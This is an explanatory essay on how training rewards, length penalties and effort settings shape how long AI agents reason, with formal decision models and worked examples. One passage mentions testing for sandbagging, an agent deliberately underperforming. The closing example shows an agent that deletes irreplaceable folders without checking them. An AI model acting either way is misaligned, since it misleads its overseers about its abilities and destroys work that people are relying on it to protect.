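# How training incentives shape how much AI agents deliberate

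## What it means for an AI agent to choose how long to think

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, takes an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and acts again until it stops. Most current agents also write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, this reasoning can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for one response. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one.

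Deliberation effort is how much computation an agent uses before it answers or acts. Researchers usually measure it in reasoning tokens and, for agents, also in steps and tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a search engine or a code interpreter). The model learns how much to deliberate mostly through training, not from a written rule that fixes the amount for each task, and developers and users then raise or lower that amount.

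### Why writing more can help

A language model produces each token in one pass through a stack of layers. This limits how many operations, each using the result of the one before, it can perform before the token comes out. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves this for transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve regardless of input length. With T steps of chain of thought, such a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks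 like iterated squaring, where each step needs the previous step's result, and models with few layers improved the most.

The theorem is about what a model could compute with suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It doesn't show that any particular trained model will use the extra tokens well.

### How training rewards reasoning

Models mostly learn to use reasoning tokens through reinforcement learning. The model generates several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program scores each one, and training updates the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the reasoning. For example, the program checks whether a number matches the answer key or whether code passes its tests.

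DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an influential recipe. For each question the company sampled 16 rollouts and scored them by fixed rules for correctness, plus a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then computed an advantage for each rollout, meaning how much better or worse it scored than its group:

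A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one (ignoring the tags), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes correct rollouts more probable and wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how far any single update can go. If all 16 are correct, their rewards are the same, so there is no difference to learn from.

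That reward does not include length, but if correct rollouts tend to be longer, training still makes long reasoning more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way, wrote steadily longer responses as training went on, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This doesn't prove that the longer responses caused the higher accuracy, since the model was also learning to reason better per token.

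Even this setup limited how long the model could think. DeepSeek-AI set a token cap, a hard limit on rollout length, of 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. Other developers add a length penalty, a term that lowers the score of longer responses. Some versions of GRPO also have a built-in length bias.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that models already have many basic reasoning abilities before reinforcement learning, and that this training largely teaches them when to use those abilities. If that is right, deciding when to reason is close to the main thing being trained, and the incentives around length matter more than they would if they affected only how much compute a model uses.

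### Training, settings and the run itself

An agent's effort is set at three stages. Training gives the model a general tendency toward more or less effort. The deployer then chooses an effort setting (low, medium, high and so on) and writes a prompt. During the run, the model either continues working or stops.

The large developers all sell access to the middle one. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists five levels from `low` to `max` and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI offers values from `none` to `max`, but not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, doesn't support `none`. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar control, with three levels on Gemini 3.8 Flash and `medium`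 as the default.

An effort setting differs from a cap on output, which Google's infrastructure enforces from outside the model without changing how the model allocates its thinking. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, it returns a truncated or empty answer, and the customer still pays for the thinking tokens.

Current models vary how much they think within a given setting. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, so it may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning. When using tools, Claude typically does most of its reasoning on the first request after new user input, and it can skip reasoning on later requests that only process tool results, even at the `max` setting. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. Adding "Please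 think hard before responding" to a message encourages thinking on that turn.

The three places are closely entangled. According to the same page, Anthropic's system writes the effort value into the prompt. The setting is therefore an input to the model rather than an external limit on it, and the effect of "low" on an agent depends on how the weights respond to it.

### What "choose" means

*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) states the agent's choice formally. Let x_t stand for everything in the context before turn t: the task and all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. Let π_θ be the policy, the rule by which a model with weights θ assigns probabilities to what comes next. At each turn the agent does one of two things:

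- reason, then act: r_t ~ π_θ(· | x_t), then a_t ~ π_θ(· | x_t, r_t)
- act directly: a_t ~ π_θ(· | x_t)

Here r_t is the reasoning, a_t is the action, and "~" means "sampled from". Stopping partway through a trace also depends on sampling. At every point the model gives some probability to a marker that ends the reasoning, and the reasoning ends when the model samples that marker.

An agent chose to stop thinking if a learned policy produced the end marker in these circumstances and might not have in others. A chess program chooses a move in roughly the same sense. This use of "chose" doesn't imply consciousness or intent. Experimenters can still test what affects the choice by changing the stakes, the price of tokens or the apparent audience in the context and seeing whether the agent's effort changes. Such an experiment could reveal sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's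 ability on a test.

The policy isn't especially well tuned to difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning effort rose with problem complexity but fell on the hardest problems, even though the models had tokens left. Other work in their survey found that trace length often reflected how close a problem was to the training data rather than how much computation it required.

### Why token counts are an imperfect measure

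Counting reasoning tokens is a reasonable way to study effort on a single mathematics question. It can be very misleading for agents, because an agent that reasons less may take more actions instead.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compares effort settings on tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off (`none`), the agent averaged 21.5 model calls per task, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. The `none` setting involves the least work measured in reasoning tokens, but far more than `low` measured in steps or money, since each extra call makes the model process the growing history again.

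The better mix of thinking and acting seems to depend on the task, so I don't read the opposite results of two papers as a contradiction. In the experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that thought longer made fewer tool calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, and outperformed agents that thought briefly and called tools often. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that, for a given total of tokens, more steps of interaction worked better than longer reasoning at each step.

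An agent cannot reason its way to a fact that only the environment can supply. If it has the facts but a poor plan, more tool calls mostly repeat the mistake.

A model can also do computation that its written reasoning doesn't show. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers with suitable training could solve certain parallelizable problems better when they produced a row of dots in place of a chain of thought than when they answered immediately. The dots carried no information, but they gave the model extra passes in which to compute. The experiments used special tasks, so they don't show that commercial models do the same.

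The opposite problem is that agents write text they don't need. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, separate token cost, the overall bill, from token waste, the part one could delete without losing anything useful. They had a language model mark restatements, repeated lookups and padding in agents' records, then deleted the marked passages and let the agent carry on. Pruning during the run removed 41–46% of the reasoning of one model, Kimi K3, and largely preserved its performance on two benchmarks. But deleting the marked text after the first turn on one benchmark lowered the share of tasks solved from 75.3% to 65.6%, so some of the early text marked as waste was useful.

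### Too much thinking and too little

Whether an agent thought too long depends on what the next token would have bought. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, define the marginal utility of reasoning at a budget of t tokens as the change in accuracy from a little more:

MU(t) = Acc(t + Δt) − Acc(t), with Δt = 500 tokens

One study forced two open models to stop at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early. On AIME problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and kept improving up to about 8,000 for the hardest. In one case, the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens but had changed it to 198 by 8,000.

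Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut otherwise unchanged reasoning traces at many points and sampled 16 answers from each cut. Across six open models, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the point where measured accuracy first reached its maximum. This figure needs some care because an agent can't tell mid-run where its accuracy will peak, and picking the best of many noisy estimates makes the peak look higher than it was.

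Zhou and colleagues reserve "overthinking" for negative marginal utility, where more reasoning makes the answer worse. In a looser sense, the term also covers cases where the next token still helps a little, but not enough to justify the time and compute it takes. Under-deliberation means spending less effort than the people the agent works for would want, given the stakes and the time and compute required.

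Suppose a coding agent makes one last small edit after its tests have passed, and must decide whether to rerun them. There is a 1 in 50 chance that the edit broke something, the tests would catch the break, and missing it would take up three hours of an engineer's time. Rerunning the tests therefore saves the engineer 3.6 minutes on average. If a rerun is as inconvenient to her as losing one minute, she wants it done. But an agent whose training made a rerun as unattractive as a ten-minute loss will skip it, even if it judges the odds correctly, and the engineer will get less checking than she wants.

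### Who sets the price of thinking

Anthropic faced this disagreement publicly in 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 4 because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced delay on most tasks. Users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most stayed on the medium default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

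Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported a widely shared analysis of the agent's behavior, apparently by a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It described a shift from reading files before making changes to editing first, and more stopping too early. The head of Claude Code disputed the analysis, saying that the company had hidden the reasoning trace from view but had not reduced the reasoning. Because of this dispute and a separate bug that discarded earlier reasoning in some sessions from March 26, the complaints are weak evidence about what medium effort does by itself. They are better evidence that many customers disagreed with how Anthropic weighed delay and usage limits against quality. According to Nolan, people paying for the Pro version of Claude's desktop app could not change the default.

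In that case, the penalty on thinking was at least a visible, named setting. The caps and penalties used in training also discourage long thinking, and the agent carries that tendency into every task. So who decides how much improvement justifies more thinking, and does the agent's standard match that of the people it serves? Users can't easily tell. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose worth the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. A successful run shows that the agent solved the task, but not whether half the thinking would have been enough.

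## The value-of-computation model and how well AI models fit it

Economists and computer scientists worked out how to value a step of thought decades before language models began to reason in text. Their central quantity, the value of computation, is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thought, minus the value of the time and other resources that step uses. Under the stopping rule, an agent keeps thinking while some available step has positive value and acts when none does. An engineer and her coding agent could both accept this rule and still disagree about whether to rerun the tests, because they value a minute differently.

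### From "good enough" to worth the cost

In the standard economic theory of the 1950s, a rational person could compute which of the available options was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) objected that nobody had evidence of people doing such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computing power as part of the problem, like a limit on how fast an animal can run.

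Simon's chooser sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it, which economists now call satisficing. A house seller, for example, sets an acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in until one meets it. Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that a middle-game chess position could legally develop in about 10²⁴ ways over the next sixteen moves. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he reduced this to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

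Satisficing doesn't specify how high the aspiration level should be. Simon saw that if payoffs and search costs were measured in the same units, one could speak of an "optimal degree of persistence". He didn't pursue the idea, because people and animals generally don't know those costs. The later theory assumes that the agent, or at least its designer, does know them.

The next step came in 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they would improve the final decision, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good wanted to control search in chess programs. Two decades later, several groups were turning the proposal into working theory. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined an expected value of computation in terms of how further work might change an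 agent's probabilities. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the idea to the board game Othello. Its program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which computations to run. Most later work takes its definition of the value of computation from papers that Russell and Wefald published in 1991.

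### The definition and the stopping rule

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a compact version of that definition, which they also turned into a training reward. Write b for the agent's current beliefs, c for a computation it could perform, and b′ for its beliefs afterwards. Then:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E[U(a′) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

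U(a) is the utility of action a, and the outer E averages over the results that computation c might produce. The value of c is the expected utility of the best action the agent could pick after the computation, minus that of the best action it can pick now, minus the cost of c. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, or acts if no computation has a positive value.

Suppose a coding agent has two candidate fixes for a bug, and a working fix is worth 1. The agent thinks fix A will work with probability 0.6 and fix B with probability 0.5. Reading one more file would move its estimate for B to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. If the estimate rises, the agent switches to B, and otherwise it stays with A. Reading the file therefore raises its average chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7. That gain is worth 0.1, so the agent should read the file if doing so uses resources worth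 less than that.

If the file could only move B to 0.55 or 0.45, the agent would choose A either way, so reading it would be a pure loss even though it would reduce the agent's uncertainty about B. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that information gain and the one-step value of computation coincide under logarithmic loss, one way of scoring decisions, but not in general. This is one way the value-of-computation model differs from rational inattention, a model that penalizes an agent according to how much uncertainty it removes.

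An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose the first file can move B only to 0.6 or 0.4. At best B ties with A, so reading that file by itself gains nothing, and the agent would not open it. But if B does reach 0.6, a second file would move it to 0.8 or 0.4, and reading that one gains 0.1 on average. An agent that plans to read the second file only if B reaches 0.6 will read it half the time, so the plan gains 0.05 on average. Subtracting 0.02 for each file read takes off 0.03 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.02.

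Russell and Wefald used the one-step assumption in their Othello program even though they showed that it fails in general. According to Hay and colleagues, it tends to make an agent stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the one-step rule never makes an agent continue when the optimal rule would stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value of a computation c as the improvement from performing c and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. An agent can rarely calculate this exactly, because finding the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the original problem.

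The difficulty is acute for language models because one token by itself almost never changes the answer, so an agent that valued tokens one at a time would stop immediately. It makes more sense to value a longer stretch of reasoning, such as checking a case or trying a different method.

Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information (the expected gain from learning exactly how good every option is) divided by the penalty for each computation. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.0001, the average is at most 10,000.

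A single run can last far longer than average. In one of their examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It simulates the second option until the gap between successes and failures is large enough. As long as the two counts stay nearly even, the agent is right to continue, and there is no fixed limit on how long this can last. So one very long attempt doesn't show that the agent should have stopped sooner, even if the attempt fails.

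The value of thinking also depends on what the agent would do otherwise. In another of their examples, raising the value of a known fallback option changes which of two uncertain options the agent should investigate. If the fallback is good enough, all further investigation is pointless. For an AI agent, the fallback might be handing the task back to a person. An agent that sees almost no downside in doing so will think less than one that treats it as failure.

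### Who does the optimizing

Calculating the value of every thought would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, have an answer to this for people. They define the best strategy h for a situation as the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]

where u is the utility of the resulting judgment or decision, t_h is how long the strategy takes, ρ is the mental resources it ties up, and λ is what those resources would be worth elsewhere, per unit of time. Evolution, development and learning solve this problem, in their account, and leave people with simple strategies that they can use without doing the calculation.

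Reinforcement learning could play the same role for a language model. Across many problems, it favors some ways of allocating effort over others, and the trained model needn't represent the value of computation. Researchers can therefore test the theory by measuring effort alone, even if the model never weighs whether more computation is worthwhile in its reasoning trace.

Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a "methodological device" and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The last step of their method is to revise the assumed constraints or the problem itself when predictions fail. Such revisions are reasonable when building a theory of the mind, but they make the theory hard to refute, because almost any amount of thinking is optimal under some assumed cost of thinking. For a convincing test, the experimenter must know that cost or be able to change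 it. People don't always follow the best policy where researchers have calculated it. For example, when people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence before committing than they would under the policy that earns the most points per second.

For people, the penalty on thinking arises naturally because time spent on one problem is lost to others. Griffiths (2020) points out in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that each person has one brain of fixed capacity for every problem they meet. Computer scientists who run short of computation can often add more. An AI agent's λ therefore depends much more on what people decide to penalize in training and what they decide to charge for.

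### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an agent's accuracy after t tokens of reasoning is

p(t) = P(1 − e^(−t/τ))

P is the upper limit on the agent's accuracy, and τ controls how slowly accuracy approaches it. After τ tokens, accuracy has covered about 63% of the distance to P, so a larger τ means a harder problem. The agent gains R for a correct answer and loses λ for each token, so its objective is R·p(t) − λt.

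One more token adds (RP/τ)·e^(−t/τ) in expected reward. The agent should stop when that falls to λ, which gives

t* = τ·ln(RP/(λτ)), or zero if that is negative.

With R = 1, P = 0.9 and λ = 0.0001 per token, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the value of one correct answer.

| τ | Best length t* | Accuracy at t* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,445 tokens | 85% |
| 2,000 | 3,008 tokens | 70% |
| 8,000 | 942 tokens | 10% |
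| 10,000 | 0 tokens | 0% |

At τ = 10,000, the first token would add 0.00009 in expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.0001, so the agent doesn't start. A real agent could still guess, and would sometimes be right. The agent writes the most tokens when τ = RP/(λe), which is about 3,311 here, and writes none once τ reaches RP/λ, or 9,000. An agent penalized for each token therefore thinks most about problems of medium difficulty and doesn't work on the hardest ones. At τ = 8,000, just below the cutoff, it writes fewer tokens than it would on the easy problem and fails nine times out of ten.

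The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues described much the same hump in real models, but this is weak evidence that those models weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the computation it requires. A model could also stop early because it loses track of long problems or because its training included few solutions to them.

Measured accuracy curves flatten out roughly as the example assumes. In the forced-budget experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 37.8% at 2,000, 46.5% at 4,000, 50.2% at 6,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000. If the penalty for every 1,000 tokens equals 2 percentage points of accuracy, the best of these budgets is 4,000, because the next 2,000 tokens add 3.7 points of accuracy and 4 points of penalty. With half that penalty, the best is 8,000. With the penalty in the table above, 10 points per 1,000 tokens,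 the agent should stop at 500, where its accuracy is 28.2%.

The exponential curve always rises, but the model's measured accuracy fell at the largest budgets. When there is no penalty for using tokens (λ = 0), the formula gives no finite optimal budget because each extra token helps a little, whereas the measured curve implies that the agent should eventually stop.

### The price in training and the price in use

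The λ used to train an agent may not match the expense and delay its tokens cause for the person who deploys it. A developer picks a length penalty partly to keep training affordable and responses readable, and applies it to every problem in the training set. The deployer pays for each token and may also have someone waiting. How much the delay matters depends on the task, since a pause that would annoy a person at a keyboard makes no difference in a job that runs overnight.

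Suppose training has given an agent a λ of 0.0001, but a customer's true λ is half that. The last column below shows how much worse off the customer is, in units of one correct answer, than if the agent had used her λ.

| τ | Length the agent chooses | Length the customer wants | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,445 tokens | 1,792 tokens | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 3,008 tokens | 4,394 tokens | 0.031 |
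| 10,000 | 0 tokens | 5,878 tokens | 0.106 |

She would barely notice the effect of the wrong price on the easy problem. On the hard one, the agent doesn't try, although she would gladly have paid for 5,878 tokens to get a 40% chance of success. If real agents behave similarly, a customer who tests one on routine tasks will see almost none of the damage from a wrong price.

Stakes also affect the optimal amount of deliberation, t*. The value of a correct answer, R, and the penalty per token, λ, affect t* only through their ratio, so doubling R has the same effect as halving λ. Training that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 teaches the agent nothing about stakes, yet the same agent may later work on both a throwaway script and a payment system. It can respond to the difference only if it has learned from something else, such as human-written text or other parts of its training, that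 some mistakes matter more.

### Do models economize when nobody charges them?

Under the formula, an agent that isn't penalized for using tokens has no reason to save them. However, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) conclude in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that resource rationality emerges in language models without any reward for using less computation.

They gave 3,000 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen3 "thinking" model, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each. The first two learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Each puzzle lists 3 to 16 candidate variables, each on or off, and the results of several trials. Exactly two variables determine the outcome, by a logical rule such as AND or XOR (true when exactly one of the two is on), and the model has to find the pair.

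A solver can test the possible pairs one at a time, or it can go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial contradicts. Both methods take similar work in the worst case, but elimination can finish much sooner, provided the solver can keep track of many pairs at once. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with 16.

With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs, but they shifted toward elimination as the number of variables grew. The shift was weaker for XOR and its opposite, XNOR, and the Qwen models almost never used elimination on those rules. Hu, Roshan and Varma attribute this to how many pairs a trial can rule out. One positive trial under AND rules out every pair in which either variable was off, whereas a trial under XOR shrinks the list of possible pairs more slowly, so tracking the whole list helps less.

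The XOR result is the most interesting part of the study, because the models' choice of method depended on the structure of the puzzle as well as its size. But it doesn't establish that the models are resource-rational. A resource-rational solver should change methods at a different point when tokens become more expensive or when several puzzles share one budget. The experiment never varied the cost of reasoning, so it couldn't test whether the models would do this.

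The experiment also did not establish that switching saved anything. That would require comparing the tokens and errors of the two methods on the same puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right at every puzzle size, so its accuracy can't reveal a trade-off. The researchers measured effort by counting characters, and the counts rose steadily with the numbers of variables and trials, as they would for any solver that works through a bigger table in writing.

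The statistical fit was also modest. The researchers' best model for predicting which method a language model would use had a pseudo-R² of 0.160, and a model using only the number of possible pairs had 0.147. A pseudo-R² can't be read as the share of variation explained, as an ordinary R² can. Another language model had labeled the methods, and it matched human labels only 86% of the time on a test set. Labeling errors would weaken any fit, but much of what decided the method must still be something other than the puzzle's size and number of trials.

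Imitation could account for some of the switching. People who write out solutions change methods when a list gets long, and language models learn from their text, so a model could copy the habit without being sensitive to how much computation each method would take it. Hu, Roshan and Varma suggest that long traces may reflect limits on how well a model's attention keeps track of intermediate results, rather than a deliberate use of resources. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained under a token cap, so there was some pressure on length even though its reward didn't penalize computation.

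### Noticing difficulty and deciding to persist

Another approach is to compare models with people, for whom thinking takes time and can be tedious. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, reasoning models also tend to produce longer traces on problems that take people longer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed data from that project and found that the resemblance is only partial.

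Wang distinguishes difficulty registration, which is whether an agent spends more effort on harder problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how it distributes further work once it has run into difficulty. A trace's length reflects both. Two students might both spend longest on question 9, but one sees that an approach is failing and quits, while the other fills three pages and gets it wrong. We can't detect this difference by correlating effort with difficulty across problems.

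The value-of-computation model gives a reason to separate judging difficulty from deciding how long to think, because difficulty affects the decision to continue only through what it implies about the next step. In the worked example, raising τ from 500 to 2,000 doubles the best length, but raising it to 10,000 reduces the best length to zero. An agent could therefore rank the three problems perfectly by difficulty and still get the amount of thinking badly wrong. Psychologists make a related distinction between monitoring and control. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes these as two flows of information, one for tracking how the work is going and one for deciding whether to continue.

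Wang's main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The data included 4,091 human attempts. The models tended to produce longer traces on harder puzzles, as measured by human times, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations across puzzles ranging from 0.16 to 0.30.

To study persistence, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' successful traces were about 21% shorter. In a combined analysis, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

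Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people evidently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. Accounting for the number of edits roughly halved the link between time and success, so successful attempts took longer partly because people kept editing.

Failed model traces also differed in wording from successful ones of similar length. They contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", on the visual puzzles and more repetition on a relational reasoning task. Oh and Gobet cite related evidence that models which start down a poor path seldom recover, which lowers accuracy by roughly 20%. More tokens do little to help a run in that state, so an agent with good monitoring would start over or stop.

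The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. On INTUIT, which asks for physical and social judgments about short stories, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (−0.41), and the human part of it was not statistically clear by itself. The difference was largest on Cortes, the relational task, but the evidence was weakest. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. The models' pattern reversed only in a joint analysis of the 58 problems that the groups shared, which gave a difference of −0.97, and the much larger human sample largely determines the baseline for each problem in that analysis. Each model also made only 5 to 8 errors on Cortes, so the result should be given little weight.

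The visual-puzzle result has limits too. The models failed most of the puzzles. QwQ-32B, one of the Qwen models, got 380 of 400 wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of 298 wrong. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result compares different models on the same puzzle and doesn't show that any one model's longer attempts fail more often. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it was wrong in the Cortes data, so training models to reason at length may not fully explain the long failures. All the models are open-weight and well behind the current frontier.

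People and models had different incentives to stop, so the data don't show that people allocate effort well and models badly. A person who gives up on a puzzle early saves time, but a model rewarded only for its final answer gains nothing by stopping. Under the stopping rule, such a model should keep writing if another thousand tokens have any chance of helping. We would therefore expect it to produce long failed traces on problems that are mostly too hard for it.

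Wang considers several explanations for the long reasoning traces. A model might overestimate how much further reasoning will help. It might estimate this correctly but give almost no weight to the number of tokens it uses, or training might have rewarded features of long responses for their own sake. These explanations call for different remedies. A larger penalty on tokens would shorten the traces in each case, but if the model's estimates are wrong, it would also make the model abandon some problems it could have solved. To measure how much the extra tokens help, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts at the same problem.

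## The rational-inattention model: what an agent takes the trouble to find out

An agent can stop thinking at a sensible moment and still have thought about the wrong things. A coding agent might read a dozen files to choose between two equally good fixes but never check whether the database it is about to edit is the live one. In the rational-inattention model, an agent chooses which facts to learn and how reliably to learn them, and it incurs a penalty proportional to how much uncertainty the learning removes.

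The idea comes from the economist Christopher Sims. According to Engh (2026), Sims argued that economic variables might change slowly because people can process only so much information.

### Measuring what an agent learns

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions per case that someone would need to ask to learn the truth about a long series of cases. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, or one question per toss. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because "heads" is usually a safe guess. If state k has probability p_k, the formula is

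H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Mutual information is the average fall in entropy from seeing a signal. For the fair coin, a witness who is always right gives one bit, one who is right 88.1% of the time gives 0.47 bits, and one who guesses gives none.

In the usual version of the model, the agent picks a signal s about the state of the world x, sees it, and takes an action a. It makes these choices to maximize

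E[U(a, x)] − κ · I(x; s)

Here U is the payoff, I is the mutual information, and κ is the penalty per unit of information. The examples below use natural logarithms, so information is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) uses a fixed limit on information instead of a penalty for each unit. When more depends on the answer, an agent facing the penalty will learn more, but an agent with a fixed limit can't. A token cap resembles Sims's limit, and a length penalty resembles the per-unit penalty.

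The rational-inattention model describes which facts the agent checks, but not the order in which it checks them. Unlike the value-of-computation model, it has no stopping rule, because the agent can design any signal and commits to it in advance.

### The choice rule

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved the model for an agent choosing from a finite list of options. The solution is a version of the logit, a standard formula in economics for choices that are partly random, with better options more likely. If option i would pay v_i in the actual state, the agent chooses it with probability

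P_i(v) = P⁰_i e^(v_i/κ) / Σ_j P⁰_j e^(v_j/κ)

P⁰_i is how often the agent picks option i on average, over all the states it might face. When the options look alike beforehand, these weights are equal and cancel out, which leaves the ordinary logit. Otherwise they make the agent more likely to pick options that looked good before it checked anything. The agent chooses the weights to maximize the expected value of κ log Σ P⁰_j e^(v_j/κ). If an option's weight is zero, the agent never picks it, however good it turns out to be.

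Matějka and McKay's example is a commuter choosing between a train, whose speed she knows, and two buses, whose speeds she doesn't. If she knows that one bus is faster than the train and the other is slower, she ignores the train and finds out which bus to take. If she knows that the buses are equally fast, she treats them as one option. She never takes the trouble to get information that wouldn't change her choice.

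Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which can't happen under the ordinary logit. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5 and a risky one pays 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. If the state is unlikely enough, the agent takes the safe option without checking the state. If a third option is then added that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one, finding out the state becomes worthwhile, and the agent will sometimes pick the risky option it used to ignore. So an agent that never checks some fact in one setting may well check it in another where more depends on it.

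### A rare hazard

The numbers here are illustrative. An agent is clearing disk space and must decide whether to delete a folder, which is either disposable or the only copy of someone's work. It earns 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

If the two cases are equally likely, the rule gives an accuracy of

e^(1/κ) / (1 + e^(1/κ))

or 88.1% at κ = 0.5 and 73.1% at κ = 1. The agent could pay to be certain, but it wouldn't want to. At κ = 0.5, certainty costs 0.35 and leaves it with 0.65, while 88.1% accuracy costs 0.16 and leaves it with 0.72.

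Now suppose that 95% of folders are disposable. At κ = 0.5, checking is worth the effort only until the agent is 88.1% confident. The agent starts out 95% confident that any given folder is disposable, so it checks nothing and deletes every folder, including the irreplaceable ones.

The maximization above implies that an agent with reward R checks only when e^(R/κ) exceeds the prior odds, 0.95/0.05 = 19. With a reward of 1, κ must be below 1/ln 19, or about 0.34. With κ at 0.5, the reward must be above 0.5 · ln 19, or about 1.47.

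| κ | Accuracy, even prior | Accuracy, 95% disposable | Irreplaceable folders spared, 95% disposable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 87% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the agent is checking. At κ = 0.5, the agent is more accurate on the job where it never checks. At κ = 0.3, it is right 96.6% of the time but deletes two-thirds of the irreplaceable folders.

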